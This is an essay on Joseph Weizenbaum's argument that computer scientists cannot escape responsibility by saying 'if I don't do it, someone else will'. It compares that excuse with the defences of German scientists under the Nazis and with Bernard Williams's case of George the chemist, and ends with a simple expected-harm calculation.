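# Joseph Weizenbaum on "if I don't do it, someone else will" and the excuses of scientists in Nazi Germany

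## What Weizenbaum wrote and said, 1972 to 1986

Joseph Weizenbaum (1923–2008) was a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and one of the best-known critics of his field. From 1972 on, he argued that computer scientists are responsible for the effects of their work, and that none of them can escape this responsibility by saying "if I don't do it, someone else will". He was thinking mostly of weapons and surveillance, but also of the academics of Hitler's Germany, the country of his childhood.

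Weizenbaum grew up in Berlin in a Jewish family that left in 1936 to escape the Nazis, according to Nicholas Carr's *Eliza's world*, on the blog Rough Type. In America he studied mathematics, helped design the country's first computer banking system for the Bank of America around 1960, and joined MIT in 1963. Three years later he introduced ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist in typed conversation. His secretary had watched him build it, yet she asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. He found this disturbing, according to The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?*, and told the story for the rest of his life. The reaction to ELIZA led him to write about how computers affect people.

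### Four claims that sound alike

People use "someone else will" to make several different claims. An engineer offered a job writing software that steers missiles may say that taking it is acceptable because someone else would do it anyway, which is the *replacement excuse*. Or she may say that she ought to take it because whoever got the job in her place would do more harm with it, which is the *worse-replacement argument*.

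The *inevitability claim* is the broader idea that the technology will arrive whatever any person or group decides. In the *neutral-tool excuse*, the engineer points to how other people choose to use the technology rather than to their choices to build it. She argues that her software could do good or ill and that she can't know which, so she isn't responsible.

Both the replacement excuse and the worse-replacement argument depend on the *counterfactual effect* of taking the job, which is the difference between what happens if she takes it and what would have happened otherwise. The difference is zero in the replacement excuse and favours taking the job in the worse-replacement argument. Weizenbaum repeatedly attacked the replacement excuse, the inevitability claim and the neutral-tool excuse. He did not mention the worse-replacement argument in his 1972 article, 1985 interview or 1986 talk.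 This is a real gap, because it is the argument a conscientious person is most likely to find persuasive.

### The article of 1972

*On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972), an article in *Science*, is mostly about a different worry. Weizenbaum argues that people had let technology determine which questions they asked. Faced with an enormous data bank, a technologist asks what wizardry will make it safe, where a simple man would ask whether we need it. Governments and armies were also coming to rely on gigantic programs, including those that selected targets in Vietnam. Teams wrote these programs over many years. By the time a system came into use, most of the original programmers had left, and nobody understood the whole of it or felt responsible for its output.

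He asks only near the end what an individual computer scientist should do about this. His first, modest answer is to stop overselling. He then turns to three technologies that looked like the obvious next step: gigantic computer systems, computer networks and speech recognition. He asks whether governments would not use speech recognition mainly to spy on private conversations. Plenty of his colleagues would have replied that it was coming anyway. He writes that to say so is "to surrender one's humanity", because the reply can rest only on the conviction that society has already lost control of its technology, or on the "thoroughly immoral position" that if you don't do it, someone else will.

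Weizenbaum first discusses the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will" as one of two possible supports for the inevitability claim. He rejects both. The other is the belief that technology determines its own course and individuals can only watch, which he considers a dream that comes true because people believe it.

He speaks of the technologies themselves in more careful terms than "thoroughly immoral". He says that speech recognition and computer networks may be evil, not that they are, and that nobody who claims autonomy and dignity can accept them as inevitable. He also says that the effect of computers on society lies "at least in part" in the hands of the individual computer scientist.

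In the article, Weizenbaum calls the excuse immoral but doesn't argue for this harsh verdict, as if any decent reader would see why. He hints at a reason only in the last paragraph, where he says that the fundamental question for a scientist is "what shall I be?" and not "what shall I do?". If that is the question, it doesn't matter that somebody else may well build the listening machine, because a scientist who refuses still avoids becoming a person who builds such machines.

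### *Computer Power and Human Reason*

Weizenbaum returned to the subject four years later in his best-selling book, *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), where he called the myth of inevitability a tranquilizer of the conscience (p. 241). Believing that nothing depends on anyone's decision eases a person's conscience, whether or not the belief is true.

The book's tenth chapter attacks what he calls the imperialism of *instrumental reason*, meaning reasoning only about means and never about whether the end is right. He took the term from the German philosopher Max Horkheimer, and as the historian Philipp Sarasin (2022) points out, it limits the attack to this one kind of reasoning rather than reason as such. Eric Breymann's *Verantwortung des Wissenschaftlers und mögliche Grenzen für die Forschung*, a set of slides for a student seminar, repeats an everyday example from Weizenbaum's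 later German lectures. Someone finds a wallet full of money and hands it in because spending or banking the money might have brought trouble with the tax office. That is instrumental reason. Another finder might also hand it in but give an entirely different kind of reason: "That's how I was brought up."

In the same chapter Weizenbaum tells of a university officer who publicly defended a decision that many students and teachers opposed on moral grounds. The officer said the university could have taken a moral stand, but asked what good that would have done. Weizenbaum answered that the good of a moral act lies in the act itself. The officer's remark is very close to the replacement excuse. It doesn't mention a substitute who would do the deed anyway, but it relies on the same reasoning, that there is no reason to take a moral stand if it would change nothing. Weizenbaum's answer supplies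 the argument missing from the *Science* article, which is that the excuse is wrong because the result is not the only thing at stake.

That is a respectable position in ethics, but people who judge actions by their results will feel that Weizenbaum has avoided the question.

Weizenbaum gave an example, though, of decent people who went wrong by concentrating on results. A lecturer at the University of St Andrews summarizes it in slides titled *Computer Power and Human Reason*. American scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They did not think it enough to oppose the bombing on moral grounds, so they offered the military an alternative, the widespread use of landmines. Their reasoning resembles the worse-replacement argument, but with a less bad weapon in place of a less bad engineer.

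Weizenbaum offered two tests for deciding which work a scientist should refuse, and the education writer Stephen Downes quotes their wording. The first rules out projects that ought to disgust any civilized person, such as coupling an animal's brain and visual system to a computer. The second rules out whatever has "irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects", and Weizenbaum's example was again automatic speech recognition. Downes finds these tests weaker than the case for having limits at all. His criticism is understandable, since a great deal of useful technology has irreversible side effects that nobody fully foresaw.

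By 1976 Weizenbaum had more to say about who wanted speech recognition. The University of St Andrews slides on this example, *And finally …*, list his points: such a system might cost too much even for a large hospital, the Navy might use it to control ships by voice, and someone might use it to monitor telephones. The lecturer adds, "Sorry Joe, AI is out there…" This is a fair comment on the cost forecast, but it doesn't answer the book. The technology arrived because some people decided to pay for it and others decided to build it, which doesn't show that it had to arrive.

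Breymann quotes two more lines from the German edition of the chapter that bear directly on the excuse. In the first, Weizenbaum writes that every individual must act as if the whole future of the world, of humanity itself, depended on him. Someone who took that seriously could not reason about who else would do the work, though Weizenbaum does not say that the future really does depend on each person. In the second, on page 276 of the English edition, he appeals to his fellow scientists to think about what they are really doing, listen to their own inner voice, and learn to say "No!" By 1984, when the magazine *Der Spiegel* reported on him, he was advising people more bluntly to say no, if need be without giving reasons.

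### The interview of 1985

In *Weizenbaum examines computers and society*, an interview for the MIT newspaper *The Tech*, Diana ben-Aaron (1985) asked how people can go on building things that they know will be used in killing. Her wording came partly from Weizenbaum, who had just objected to the word "defense", preferred "the military", and then suggested that even this was too soft and that people should say "killing people" instead.

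Weizenbaum answered that people have a series of rationalizations, such as that science and technology follow their own logic, independent of human will. He called this idea "profoundly false" but comfortable, and said that it leads to the position "if I don't do it, someone else will". In 1972 he had argued in the other direction, that the excuse supports the belief in inevitability. Each probably supports the other. He said that the excuse, taken as an ethical principle, is a "license to do anything at all", since a person could justify committing murder or rape on the grounds that someone else will do it anyway.

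The murder example shows that the excuse can't be a general principle, because no one accepts it from a murderer. But a researcher who teaches computers to see will say the comparison is unfair, because murder is wrong to begin with and computer vision isn't. To answer that objection, Weizenbaum has to show that the work itself contributes to something bad. He turned to this next, when he took up the neutral-tool excuse.

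He granted its premise. Computer vision may one day heal people who would otherwise die, and it can also guide a cruise missile. A helicopter can serve as a gunship or rescue people from a mountain pass. In an "abstract ideal society", a scientist might honestly say that nobody can tell how an invention will be used. "But we live in a concrete society", he said, where the military takes up an invention like the computer as a matter of course. He listed atomic energy, rocketry, the flights to the moon and coherent light, and claimed that the main use of each had been military. He therefore thought it unreasonable for a scientist to say that he cannot know how people will use his work, since he knows well enough who is paying for it and what they want.

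"Every one" was already too strong in 1985, when lasers had plenty of civilian uses. But the argument still holds if military use is merely likely, because ignorance is then not much of a defence.

In the interview, Weizenbaum also addressed the rationalization that military projects yield useful products, as the space program gave us Teflon. He treated it as a relative of the neutral-tool excuse. A member of his laboratory had suggested in print that the Strategic Computing Initiative, a Pentagon program for military artificial intelligence, might yield television sets that change channel on a spoken command. Weizenbaum responded by imagining that doctors were asked to work on germ warfare because it might produce antitoxins. He thought most would refuse and say that if we want antitoxins, we should work on antitoxins. He offered no evidence that doctors would refuse, but his argument for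 pursuing useful products directly is sound either way.

Weizenbaum did not claim to be better than the people he was describing. When Ben-Aaron asked whether he had worried about social effects while designing the banking system, he answered, "Not in the slightest". He had needed no excuse because the question had never occurred to him. He said the technical problems were hard (the machine had to handle checks that had been crumpled in somebody's pocket) and solving them was too much fun.

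### The Karlsruhe talk of 1986

In July 1986 Weizenbaum gave a talk in German at a conference on work and information technology in Karlsruhe, where the other speakers came from Siemens, the local nuclear research centre and universities. The talk, known in English as "Not Without Us", is the fullest statement of his case. A journal of the German computer scientists' peace movement reprinted it as *Ohne uns geht's nicht weiter* (2021).

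"Not Without Us" argues that modern weapons could not exist without the serious and even enthusiastic help of computer specialists, who therefore share the guilt for them and have the power to stop helping. It says that people who march against the bomb at the weekend but improve its guidance during the week should look at their own jobs before they scold politicians.

Much of the talk concerns how his colleagues avoid looking at the uses of their work. Weizenbaum described a doctoral student's project in which a child of six or seven sits at a screen showing a kitten and a bear, and tells the bear to say thank you when somebody gives it something. The system interprets the spoken order and changes its own program to follow it. Weizenbaum then gave what he called the translation, in which a fighter pilot's assistant system reports a column of enemy tanks and asks for orders. The pilot tells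 it to destroy such things in future without bothering him, and the rockets fly. The Strategic Computing Initiative, which had about 600 million dollars to spend over the following years, openly sought artificial intelligence for three weapons systems, including a pilot's assistant of this kind.

Weizenbaum himself raised the objection that the student may never have heard of the program and so can't be blamed. He said he met this objection every day at the Draper Laboratory, next to his office. Scientists there who worked on guidance said that the same work had taken men to the moon and would make sure that missiles aimed at Moscow hit Moscow, and that they could not know in advance which purpose they were serving. His reply improves on the one he had given the year before because it addresses the burden of proof. He argued that, given the record, anyone who claims that the military will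 not use a new technique has to show it. Until then, technical people have a duty to ask how their results will be used, and once they know, they must decide whether they could serve that purpose with their own hands.

He meant the hands almost literally. He told a colleague who worked on machines for simulating hydrogen bombs to imagine being in Hiroshima in 1945 and ask whether they would personally do that to people. If the answer was no, the colleague had to stop. If the colleague believed that only something so terrible could keep the peace, "then we can discuss that". Weizenbaum would argue against a defender of nuclear deterrence, but he conceded that such a person was addressing whether the end is right. He also told the audience that a state needs its military as a city needs its fire brigade, but that no city wants a brigade that commits arson in the next village.

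The strongest language comes in the next passage, where Weizenbaum said that nuclear bombs are machines for mass murder, not weapons. He called a nuclear bomb an "Instant Auschwitz", still an Auschwitz even without rails, transports, Mengele or Eichmann. He asked whether someone who has understood this can work on a system that steers such a bomb towards a living city.

At this point he expected the audience to object that refusal might work if everybody refused, but that this will never happen, and "if I don't do it, someone else will." He called the underlying belief that the individual is powerless the most widespread mental illness of the age. His answer had two parts. The easy part was another counterexample, in which someone justifies taking a drunk's money by saying that otherwise the next person will. He argued that this reasoning could justify any crime, so it cannot be a basis for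 moral action.

The drunk is a better example than murder because it is easy to believe that someone else would do it. A drunk asleep in the street with cash in his pocket probably will lose it to somebody. Robbing him may make almost no difference to what he loses, but it is still robbery.

Weizenbaum described the other part, what it means for a refusal to be effective, as not at all trivial. He said it was not a yes-or-no matter. Everyone would call his talk effective if it set off a strike of scientists, but he had more modest measures in mind. He could shake students and colleagues awake. He could encourage people who already thought as he did and take courage from them, since courage is as contagious as fear. He could also put the subject on the agenda and make it respectable to debate. For the large aims, such as ridding the world of nuclear arms, he pointed to American slavery, whose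 abolition had seemed impossible 150 years earlier, when the whole economy of the South depended on it.

This second answer addresses a gap in the talk's argument. "Not without us" is true of computer scientists as a profession, but the excuse is about one person, and the arms race can certainly go on without any particular one of them. Weizenbaum needed to explain how a single refusal could lead to a collective one, and his explanation was that courage is contagious. The answer also partly retreats from his 1976 book, which held that the good of a moral act lay in the act itself. In Karlsruhe he still believed that, but he was now willing to argue about consequences too, and he maintained that a person who expects none has overlooked some. He gave the audience no figures on how often one refusal leads to others.

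### Where Germany comes in

None of this yet connects the excuse to German scientists, and Weizenbaum's own words connect the two more loosely than one might expect.

The 1972 article does not mention Germany. The subject comes up in the 1985 interview, after ben-Aaron asks Weizenbaum when he began to have concerns about the social side of his work. He says it was after about ten years at MIT, and mentions the civil rights movement and the Vietnam War. What he knew of the behaviour of German academics under Hitler "weighed on me very heavily", he says, and he could not sit by and watch his own university behave in the same way. He objects to standing by, and attributes no excuse or any other words to the Germans. The excuse that someone else will do it comes up three questions later, in a discussion of American weapons work, where he uses murder and rape as comparisons.

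In the Karlsruhe talk, Weizenbaum's references to Nazi Germany and the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will" are closer together, since the "Instant Auschwitz" passage comes directly before the excuse. But he uses "Auschwitz" there as a name for the bomb. Later he mentions Bergen-Belsen to make a point about imagination. He says that if people had been able to believe that the land of poets and thinkers could build factories for killing, perhaps it would not have happened. Neither passage includes a German scientist's explanation of his own actions.

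In his 1990 Klagenfurt lecture, *Künstliche Intelligenz als Endlösung der Menschenfrage*, Weizenbaum used the Nazi phrase "final solution" for the hope of some artificial intelligence researchers that robots would replace mankind. In the discussion he again rejected the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway, saying it could justify rape. In a separate answer he said that most of those who directed the Nazis' mass murder had studied at German universities, as Josef Mengele had at Frankfurt, and that universities were still leaving something out.

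One passage in *Computermacht und Gesellschaft*, the German lectures published as a book in 2001, does attribute an excuse to scientists in the Third Reich. Weizenbaum describes researchers saying that they can't know how people will later use their work and that it isn't their job to find out. Breymann quotes the German example alongside these statements, "We are scientists, politics is none of our business, the Führer decides."

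Weizenbaum did compare the two groups' excuses, but the excuse he attributed to the Germans was about who has the right to decide. A chemist who leaves the decision to the Führer is not claiming that someone else would do the work if he refused, and he could have given the same excuse if he had been the only man in Germany able to do it. To get the claim that scientists under Hitler told themselves someone else would do it, a reader has to combine remarks that Weizenbaum made separately.

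## What German scientists said, and how well the comparison fits

German scientists left a good deal of testimony about their work for the Nazi state, but the plain excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will" is hard to find in the best-known parts of it. Some said that they had not really wanted to succeed, or that they were protecting their science. Others said that politics was not their concern, or that the victims were going to die anyway, which is closely related to the excuse that someone else would do it. The cases below are too few to show how common each excuse was, but they do show which ones people offered most readily.

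### The physicists at Farm Hall

From July 1945 to January 1946 the Allies held ten German nuclear physicists at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded their conversations. German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall* covers 6 and 7 August, when the prisoners learned of the bombing of Hiroshima.

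The replacement excuse was little use to these men, partly because they had to explain why they had failed to build a bomb. The army had set them to work on uranium at the start of the war, and in June 1942 they told the armaments minister, Albert Speer, that a bomb would take at least three to five years. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker now said that the physicists had not wanted to build it, "on principle", and would have succeeded if they had all wanted Germany to win. Otto Hahn, the co-discoverer of nuclear fission, replied that he didn't believe this but was thankful they had failed. Erich Bagge later called Weizsäcker's claim absurd, saying it might be true of Weizsäcker but not of all of them.

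Weizsäcker undercut it himself the same evening when he said they had all been convinced the thing could not be finished during the war. That fits the physicist Klaus Gottstein's account that by 1941 Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading theorist, thought a bomb was feasible in principle but beyond Germany's wartime means. The next day, though, Weizsäcker predicted history would record that the Germans had developed a peaceful uranium engine under Hitler, while the Americans and English had made "this ghastly weapon of war".

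Bagge remembered a meeting in Berlin on 8 September 1939, a week into the war. Somebody said it was an open question whether one ought to do a thing like that. Walther Bothe replied, "Gentlemen, it must be done", and Hans Geiger agreed that it must if there was the slightest chance of success. Weizsäcker objected that half of those present had been against it. If Bagge remembered correctly, somebody did ask whether the end was right, and two eminent physicists dismissed the question without giving any excuse.

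Walther Gerlach, who ran the project late in the war, had a different defence. He said he had believed the war was lost and took the project on because "we must see that German physics are preserved". He was claiming to have stayed to prevent something worse, but what he wanted to save was his profession. He also made a pure inevitability claim when Hahn said he was glad that Germany had not been the first to drop the bomb. Gerlach replied, "You cannot prevent its development." Yet he was helping to bring that development about, since by his own account he had been telling officials that whoever could threaten to use such a bomb could achieve anything.

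Weizsäcker came nearest to the replacement excuse when he said, in a remark that is awkward in translation, that it was "very cold comfort" to be able to do what other people would be able to do one day. He mentioned the thought only to say that it didn't console him. Hahn had the best claim to this excuse, since laboratories in Rome and Paris had also been bombarding uranium and somebody would surely have found fission soon, but he didn't use it. He told the British officer in charge that he felt personally responsible for hundreds of thousands of deaths and had once contemplated suicide. He took comfort in Heisenberg's suggestion that the bomb might be the quickest way of ending the war.

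The physicists did not know about the microphones, so their conversations are better evidence than a speech in court. But they were still thinking about how others would see them. Gerlach warned that one could not say some things in front of an Englishman, and Weizsäcker worried about clearing their names at home.

### Hallervorden and the brains

Julius Hallervorden faced a harder question, because he had benefited from murders he knew about. He headed a department of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Brain Research in Berlin. In June 1945 Leo Alexander, a Jewish neurologist and psychiatrist, visited him. According to *Brain Research and the Murder of the Sick* (2009), Alexander had been forced to leave Germany in 1933 and was now interviewing his former colleagues for the Allies.

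The murders were part of the Nazi "euthanasia" programme, which killed more than 70,000 disabled and sick people. Its defenders spoke of compassion and of saving money, according to a researcher interviewed in Scientific American's *Neurologists’ Role in Nazi “Racial Hygiene” Only Now Comes to Light*. Alexander wrote in *Medical Science Under Dictatorship* that expert consultants, mostly professors of psychiatry, chose the victims from brief questionnaires without ever seeing the patients.

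Hallervorden told Alexander that he had heard what was planned and had gone to the organizers himself. He told them that if they were going to kill all these people, they should "at least take the brains out" so that somebody could use them. They asked how many he could examine, and he said the more the better. He supplied jars, boxes, fixative and instructions, and the brains came in batches of 150 to 250. He spoke of "wonderful material", though he also said that he had always felt slightly nauseated when another batch arrived. He said that where the brains came from and how they reached him "was really none of my business".

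The two halves of this defence conflict. In the first, he argues that the killing would happen anyway, so collecting the brains changes nothing except that science gains. He can argue this only if he knows exactly where the brains will come from. Unlike the replacement excuse, this argument doesn't require that someone else would collect the brains if he refused. In the second half, he argues that the scientist handles the specimens and other people answer for their origin, but a scientist who has ordered brains from the killers can't rely on that division of labour.

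Hallervorden also understated his part. He admitted to 500 brains, but *Neuroscience in Nazi Europe Part I* gives the number as 697. *Julius Hallervorden (1882–1965)*, on the T4-Denkmal memorial site for the victims, says that he carried out dissections himself in the Brandenburg killing centre in October 1940.

Even the premise that Hallervorden's collecting changed nothing is doubtful. Historians who compared the victims' diagnoses found that conditions of interest to him and to Hans Heinze, an asylum director who helped start the programme, were unusually common among the patients whose brains were sent for examination. They think it very likely that the two men influenced the selections. The pattern alone doesn't prove that anyone was killed for a specimen, since Hallervorden also turned down brains he thought uninteresting, such as those of schizophrenics. But he had no grounds for assuming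 that a standing order for brains wouldn't affect the selections.

Hugo Spatz, the institute's director, pleaded ignorance. He told Alexander that no one at the institute, himself included, had received brains from the killing centres, because the SS had kept the killings secret, and he regretted that science had lost invaluable material as a result. Hallervorden, one of his section heads, then admitted that the institute had received brains from them. The physicist Lise Meitner, who had fled Germany in 1938, wrote to Hahn on 27 June 1945 that he and his colleagues had not wanted to see, because it was too inconvenient. The Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences has since applied her words to the conduct of the Prussian Academy under the Nazis.

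Mathematicians could keep a greater distance from the crimes, and they usually defended themselves by appealing to the purity of their subject. Herbert Mehrtens, a historian of mathematics, called this "irresponsible purity" in a 1994 essay of that name. He argued that the claim to be doing pure science, free of politics, made it easier to cooperate with the regime. A mathematician could offer his services to the state, take its money for his discipline and still regard the state's actions as somebody else's responsibility. This defence is close to the neutral-tool excuse, and closer still to the one Weizenbaum attributed to German scientists, that politics was none of their business.

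### What the tribunals made of these pleas

In the Doctors' Trial of 1946–47, an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried 23 people, most of them physicians, for murderous experiments on prisoners and related crimes. Several defendants said that their subjects had already been sentenced to death. Karl Gebhardt, a surgeon, had Polish women at the Ravensbrück camp infected to test drugs. He said that the women were condemned members of the resistance and that the experiments gave them a chance to live.

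Gebhardt went further than Hallervorden by claiming that he had made his victims better off. The tribunal convicted him, and he was hanged in 1948. The judges also set out ten principles for experiments on human beings, the first of which requires the subject's voluntary consent. Under that principle, it hardly matters what would otherwise have happened to the women, because a death sentence passed by somebody else does not mean they consented to the experiments.

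Wolfram Sievers, who managed the research organization of the SS, said that he had kept his post to work for the resistance. The judges answered that a resistance worker has no right to commit crimes, least of all against the people he is supposed to be protecting. Under the law that governed these trials, acting on orders could reduce a defendant's sentence but not remove his responsibility.

The most instructive ruling on the replacement argument came in another Nuremberg trial, in the case of Franz Schlegelberger, a lawyer who had been acting minister of justice. He argued that if he had resigned, a worse man would have taken his place. The judges granted that there was much truth in this. His successor, Otto Thierack, let the police take over the work of the courts, and the police murdered thousands. The tribunal still convicted Schlegelberger and sentenced him to life imprisonment, because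 he had kept his ministry in Hitler's favour by doing the regime's dirty work.

The court largely accepted that a replacement would have been worse, but still rejected the defence. A defendant who could say only that his replacement would have been just as bad had a weaker case. But the ruling is about criminal guilt for persecution, and it would be a stretch to treat it as a judgment on everyone who stays in a compromised job.

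### Otto Krayer says no

The excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will" would have been most natural, and most accurate, in the universities in 1933. That year they dismissed 614 teachers on racial or political grounds and had to fill their posts. Anyone offered one could tell himself that the dismissed man was not coming back and that another candidate would accept. Tim Ohnhäuser (2025), in *Wolfgang Heubner (1877–1957)*, knows of only one university teacher who refused to succeed a dismissed Jewish professor.

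This was Otto Krayer, a 33-year-old pharmacologist from the University of Berlin. The Prussian ministry of education had removed Philipp Ellinger from the chair of pharmacology at the Medical Academy in Düsseldorf and wanted Krayer to take it over. Krayer went to Wolfgang Heubner, the professor of pharmacology in Berlin, who advised him to accept. Krayer refused, first in person and then in a letter of 15 June 1933, which the University of Freiburg's *Otto Krayer* (2001) reproduces. He wrote that he felt excluding Jewish scientists was an injustice, that he could not see the need for it, and that he would rather turn down a post that suited him than act against his convictions.

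Krayer anticipated the reply that he should have put the good of the cause ahead of his personal scruples. He answered that he would not entrust even a far less important matter to somebody who could not stay true to himself. He wrote to Heubner that it had never occurred to him to intervene on Ellinger's behalf, and that he had an ethical problem of his own, which he could not disregard "without feeling utterly ashamed of myself". Nearly forty years later, Weizenbaum expressed much the same thought with his question "what shall I be?"

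The ministry replied five days later, in a text that the University of Freiburg has also printed. The ministry said Krayer could feel whatever he liked about government measures but could not make his teaching depend on those feelings. It ruled out a German chair for him in the near future and immediately barred him from state institutes and libraries. He had to break off further training in Göttingen and return to Berlin, where he worked on a book with the help of friends and private libraries. Heubner got the ban lifted, but Krayer obtained a year's leave and left Germany on 31 December 1933. He later told Heubner that he could not return because he could not swear the oath to Hitler. After periods in London and Beirut, he joined Harvard, where he headed the pharmacology department from 1939 to 1966.

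Because he refused, he lost his career in Germany and his country, but not his freedom. He ended up with a better post than the one he had turned down, though he could not have known in June 1933 how things would turn out.

Krayer's refusal did not help Ellinger, who emigrated to England. Otto Girndt held the chair from November 1934 and also led the academy's official lecturers' organization. If we judge only by who held the chair, the excuse that someone else would do it was correct, and Krayer achieved at most a delay.

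He did have some effect on Heubner, who had advised him to accept but wrote "Grossartig!" ("Magnificent!") in his diary when he heard of the refusal. Four months later Heubner wrote to the minister, Bernhard Rust, that he was a liberal through and through and could never inwardly affirm National Socialism where it conflicted with his convictions. He asked whether he might remain a professor. The letter may not be an example of the contagious courage that Weizenbaum described in Karlsruhe, since Ohnhäuser does not connect it to the refusal and Heubner had reasons of his own.

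Heubner kept his chair, and his conduct in it is the best evidence here in favour of staying. He gave Robert Havemann, an opponent of the regime, two security posts at his institute, according to a former student because he wanted to keep Nazis out of them. When a court sentenced Havemann to death in 1943 for resistance, Heubner and a military toxicologist declared his research indispensable to the war, and Havemann survived, whereas a worse replacement for Heubner would have let him die. Staying also changed Heubner. From September 1939 his diary is full of uncritical enthusiasm for the war, and in July 1940 he agreed with Rust that it had been right to keep him.

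### How well the comparison fits

Bernhard Pörksen pressed Weizenbaum on his use of Nazi comparisons in an interview first published in German in 2000. They were discussing the image of man, not the excuse that someone else would do the work. Weizenbaum had accused Hans Moravec, a roboticist who hoped to copy human minds into robots, of aiming at a "final solution to the question of humanity". In *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, Pörksen records telling Weizenbaum that he didn't see the purpose of the analogy. Weizenbaum replied that our history shapes all of us, and that it was no surprise if he of all people, "a German Jew", was drawn to the analogy.

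Pörksen then asked what racial mania and a professor's fantasies had in common. Weizenbaum said that Moravec did not practise the Hitler salute in front of the mirror, but that Moravec's ideas and Nazi ideology both involved degrading human beings and fantasising about a perfect new man. The Nazis had called Jews vermin, and people who think of human beings as "meat machines" may likewise stop respecting them.

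The first part of his answer explains why he noticed a likeness between German scientists and American weapons researchers, but doesn't show that the likeness holds. The same is true of his remarks about German academics and of "Instant Auschwitz". Whether the two groups are alike depends on their circumstances, which differ in ways that don't all favour the same side.

The Americans had less excuse, because they risked less by refusing. An MIT researcher who turned down a military contract in 1985 risked money and perhaps promotion, while Krayer lost his right to enter a library. Yet refusing was less dangerous in Germany than people often assume. Peter Debye, the Dutch director of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics, had to choose in 1939 between war work and leaving the country. He left, according to The New York Review of Books, and the uranium project went ahead in his institute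 without him. Heubner told an official in 1935 that he could not bring himself to say "Heil Hitler", and nothing happened to him. The regime executed three of Havemann's fellow resisters, but they had hidden people and forged papers, not just declined a job. Ohnhäuser cautions that Heubner's freedom depended on his rank, and that a junior colleague could not have argued with a minister.

The comparison fits less well when it comes to knowledge of the harm. Hallervorden knew that the patients were being murdered, and Krayer could see that the chair was vacant because of an injustice. The student who taught a cartoon bear to obey a child did not know that anyone would ever die because of the work. Weizenbaum replies that the military's record puts the burden of proof on the researcher. That may be enough to show negligence, but comparing the student with Hallervorden suggests that a likely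 future use is equivalent to a murder known to be happening, which it is not.

Democracy further complicates the comparison. A researcher in a free country can publish his objections, organize colleagues and vote against the programme, so he has less excuse for treating the outcome as fixed. But he can also say that an elected government has decided it needs the weapon, which is a far more respectable position than "the Führer decides". Weizenbaum accepted that it could be argued when he said he would discuss deterrence with anyone who believed in it. Heisenberg drew a similar distinction at Farm Hall. He thought building the bomb was a different matter for the British and American physicists because they considered Hitler a criminal.

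The physicists at Farm Hall therefore resemble Weizenbaum's colleagues more closely than Hallervorden does. They worked on something that might become a weapon, for a state that had not yet decided to build one, and the problem fascinated them. On the night after Hiroshima, Heisenberg said there must be many scientific matters still to work on.

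## Whether the excuse holds: arguments and experiments

Weizenbaum objected that the replacement excuse can't be a moral rule, because any thief or murderer could appeal to it.

A consequentialist, someone who judges acts only by their results, will answer that murderers can't use this excuse. It applies only if someone else would otherwise do the deed, which is almost never true of a murder. If a man's business partner decides not to kill him, usually no one else will, so the partner's excuse would be false. On this reading, the excuse permits a crime only if someone else really would have committed it, so it doesn't permit everything.

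That answer deals with murder but not with the drunk in the Karlsruhe talk, since the next passer-by probably will take his money. A consequentialist needs a different answer here, and a good one is that if someone else is about to take the money, it is better to take it first and give it back when the drunk wakes up. The thief compares robbing the man only with walking past him and leaves out the option that would help.

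The rule has another odd consequence, which Weizenbaum did not mention. It makes each robbery more acceptable as more people become willing to rob drunks, so that in a town full of thieves no robbery is wrong. Similarly, if a hundred qualified people apply for a post in a weapons laboratory, each can truthfully say that one of the other ninety-nine would take it. This is a better objection than the one about murder, because it accepts that someone else really would do the work.

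### George the chemist

The best-known test case comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George has just taken his doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, he has small children, and his wife's job is putting the family under strain. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he is opposed to such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will still exist if George refuses, and that the job will go to another young chemist who has no scruples and will pursue the research with more zeal. He is offering George the job partly because that zeal worries him.

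So George hears the replacement excuse and the worse-replacement argument in one conversation. If only results matter, he should clearly take the job. Williams thought the trouble was that utilitarianism makes this answer so easy. The theory makes George as responsible for what the zealous chemist would do as for what he does himself, so his deepest convictions become just one consideration in a calculation that depends largely on other people's plans. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity, meaning the connection between a person's actions and the convictions he lives by.

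In 1976 Weizenbaum asserted, without arguing for it, that the good of a moral act lies in the act itself. Williams gives a reason for believing something like it, and his reason is close to the one Krayer gave for turning down the chair in Düsseldorf. A drawback is that the people whom the weapons kill won't care whose integrity survived. Williams treated integrity as one consideration, which a large enough disaster can outweigh. In his companion case, soldiers are about to kill twenty captives but will spare nineteen if a traveller called Jim shoots the other one, and Williams thought that Jim probably should shoot.

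### Putting numbers on replacement

In Williams's example, the older chemist knows exactly what will happen if George refuses. Real people have to guess, and their estimate of how much harm refusing would prevent depends on that guess. Suppose the work does harm H. If the person refuses, a replacement appears with probability r and does k times as much harm. The expected harm after a refusal is rkH, so refusing prevents an expected harm of H(1 − rk).

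In an invented example, an engineer is considering a job on a targeting system. She puts the harm from her work at 100 units and the chance of a replacement at 0.9. If the replacement would be less effective than she is, with k = 0.8, her refusal prevents 28 units of expected harm. If the replacement would be more zealous, with k = 1.2, her refusal adds 8 units.

If he would do exactly as much harm as she would, her refusal prevents 10 of the 100 units. The replacement excuse requires that it prevent none, which is true only when rk equals exactly 1. If the units are deaths, the difference between "somebody else will almost certainly do it" and "it makes no difference" is ten people, though the two sound alike.

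The worse-replacement argument holds only if k is larger than 1/r, which is about 1.11 here. A replacement who is just over 11 percent more harmful is therefore enough to make refusal a bad act instead of a good one. Hardly anyone can judge a stranger's zeal that precisely, and the person judging usually wants the job.

The formula also leaves out delay and the replacement's previous job. If the post stays empty for the first six months of a five-year project, even a replacement who is certain to come and equally harmful does only nine-tenths of the damage, provided he doesn't make up the lost time. If he leaves a rival weapons laboratory to take the post, the harm done there may fall because his old job is vacant.

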